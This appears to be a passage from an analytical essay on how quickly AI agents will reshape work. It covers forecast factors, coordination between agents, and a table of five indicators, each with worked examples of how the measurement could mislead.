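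Across the economy, raising ability from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the forecast from 6% to 9% if the other three factors stayed the same. If removing the last residual tasks also raised those factors to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, the forecast would be 35%. AI that could do all cognitive work, which the AI Futures Project expects fairly soon, would on its own raise the forecast only to 10%. Almost all of the uncertainty would then be about how much it raised the other three factors.

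An increase in one factor can lower another. New abilities tend to be expensive at first, and the tasks agents learn last may be rare or scattered. Suppose ability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but agents are cheaper in only a fifth of the newly possible work. The share of the work they can do in which they are cheaper then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 (0.36 / 0.9), and the forecast rises only to 7.2%.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, argue that transformation depends on both the skill of each agent and thresholds in how well agents coordinate, and that tests of single agents miss these thresholds. Better coordination could change several factors at once. If an agent at an insurer could settle a claim directly with an agent at a repair shop, the firms would no longer need people to pass messages between them, even if neither agent had become better at its own work.

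### What would tell the positions apart

Asterisk's joint essay called for measurements that would show which future is coming before it arrives, and reported work in progress on some of them. The table lists five candidate measurements and what each position predicts for them.

| Indicator | Tasks left to people set the pace | Costs and reorganization set the pace | Agents spread fast once good enough |
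|---|---|---|---|
| Human-assist minutes per task | Fall, then level off well above zero | Fall slowly, and differ widely among firms with the same agent | Fall toward zero soon after each better model |
| Integration time | May fall quickly, with little effect on output | Stays at months or years even as models improve | Falls to days as agents do the installing |
| Share of agents running unsupervised | Rises, then stalls when only the hard tasks are left | Rises slowly, and last where mistakes are expensive | Rises quickly in most fields |
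| Growth of firms built around agents | Little faster than rivals, because the same tasks hold them back | Faster than established rivals for many years | Very fast, until established firms copy them or lose the market |
| Wages for residual tasks | Rise and stay high | Change little, because few firms automate enough to make the leftover work scarce | Rise briefly, then fall toward the cost of computing that can do the work |

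Human-assist minutes per task are a poor measure of progress unless the tasks stay the same. Suppose a firm's agents need 2 minutes of help per task. A better model cuts that to 1 minute, so the firm also gives the agents an equal number of harder tasks that need 10 minutes each. The average rises from 2 to 5.5 minutes even though the agents have improved.

A useful measure of integration time would run from the decision to buy an agent until it handles half of its intended cases. It should include abandoned projects. If five of ten projects finish in three months and managers give up on the other five after a year, counting only the finished ones makes integration look easier than it was.

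The share of agents working unsupervised can rise for two very different reasons. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests without a human reviewer nearly tripled. The AI reviewers may have become good enough to trust, or the people may have been overwhelmed. Tracking the errors that customers find over the following year or more would help to show which.

New firms' sales per employee, compared with those of established firms in the same business, would be a better measure than the number of new firms. That number would probably mislead, just as the flood of new phone apps is a misleading sign of a rise in useful software. If a legal start-up handled twice as many contracts per lawyer as its established rivals, and still did so after five years, that would support the view that reorganization is the hard part. If the rivals caught up within a year, that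 would support the bullish view.

Pay is the slowest of the five to respond, and averages can be misleading. A team with one senior analyst on $80 an hour and three juniors on $40 has an average wage of $50. If agents do the routine work and the firm lets two juniors go, the average rises to $60, though nobody got a raise. A researcher would need to follow the same people over several years, including the two juniors who lost their jobs, to find out whether work that agents can't do has become more valuable.
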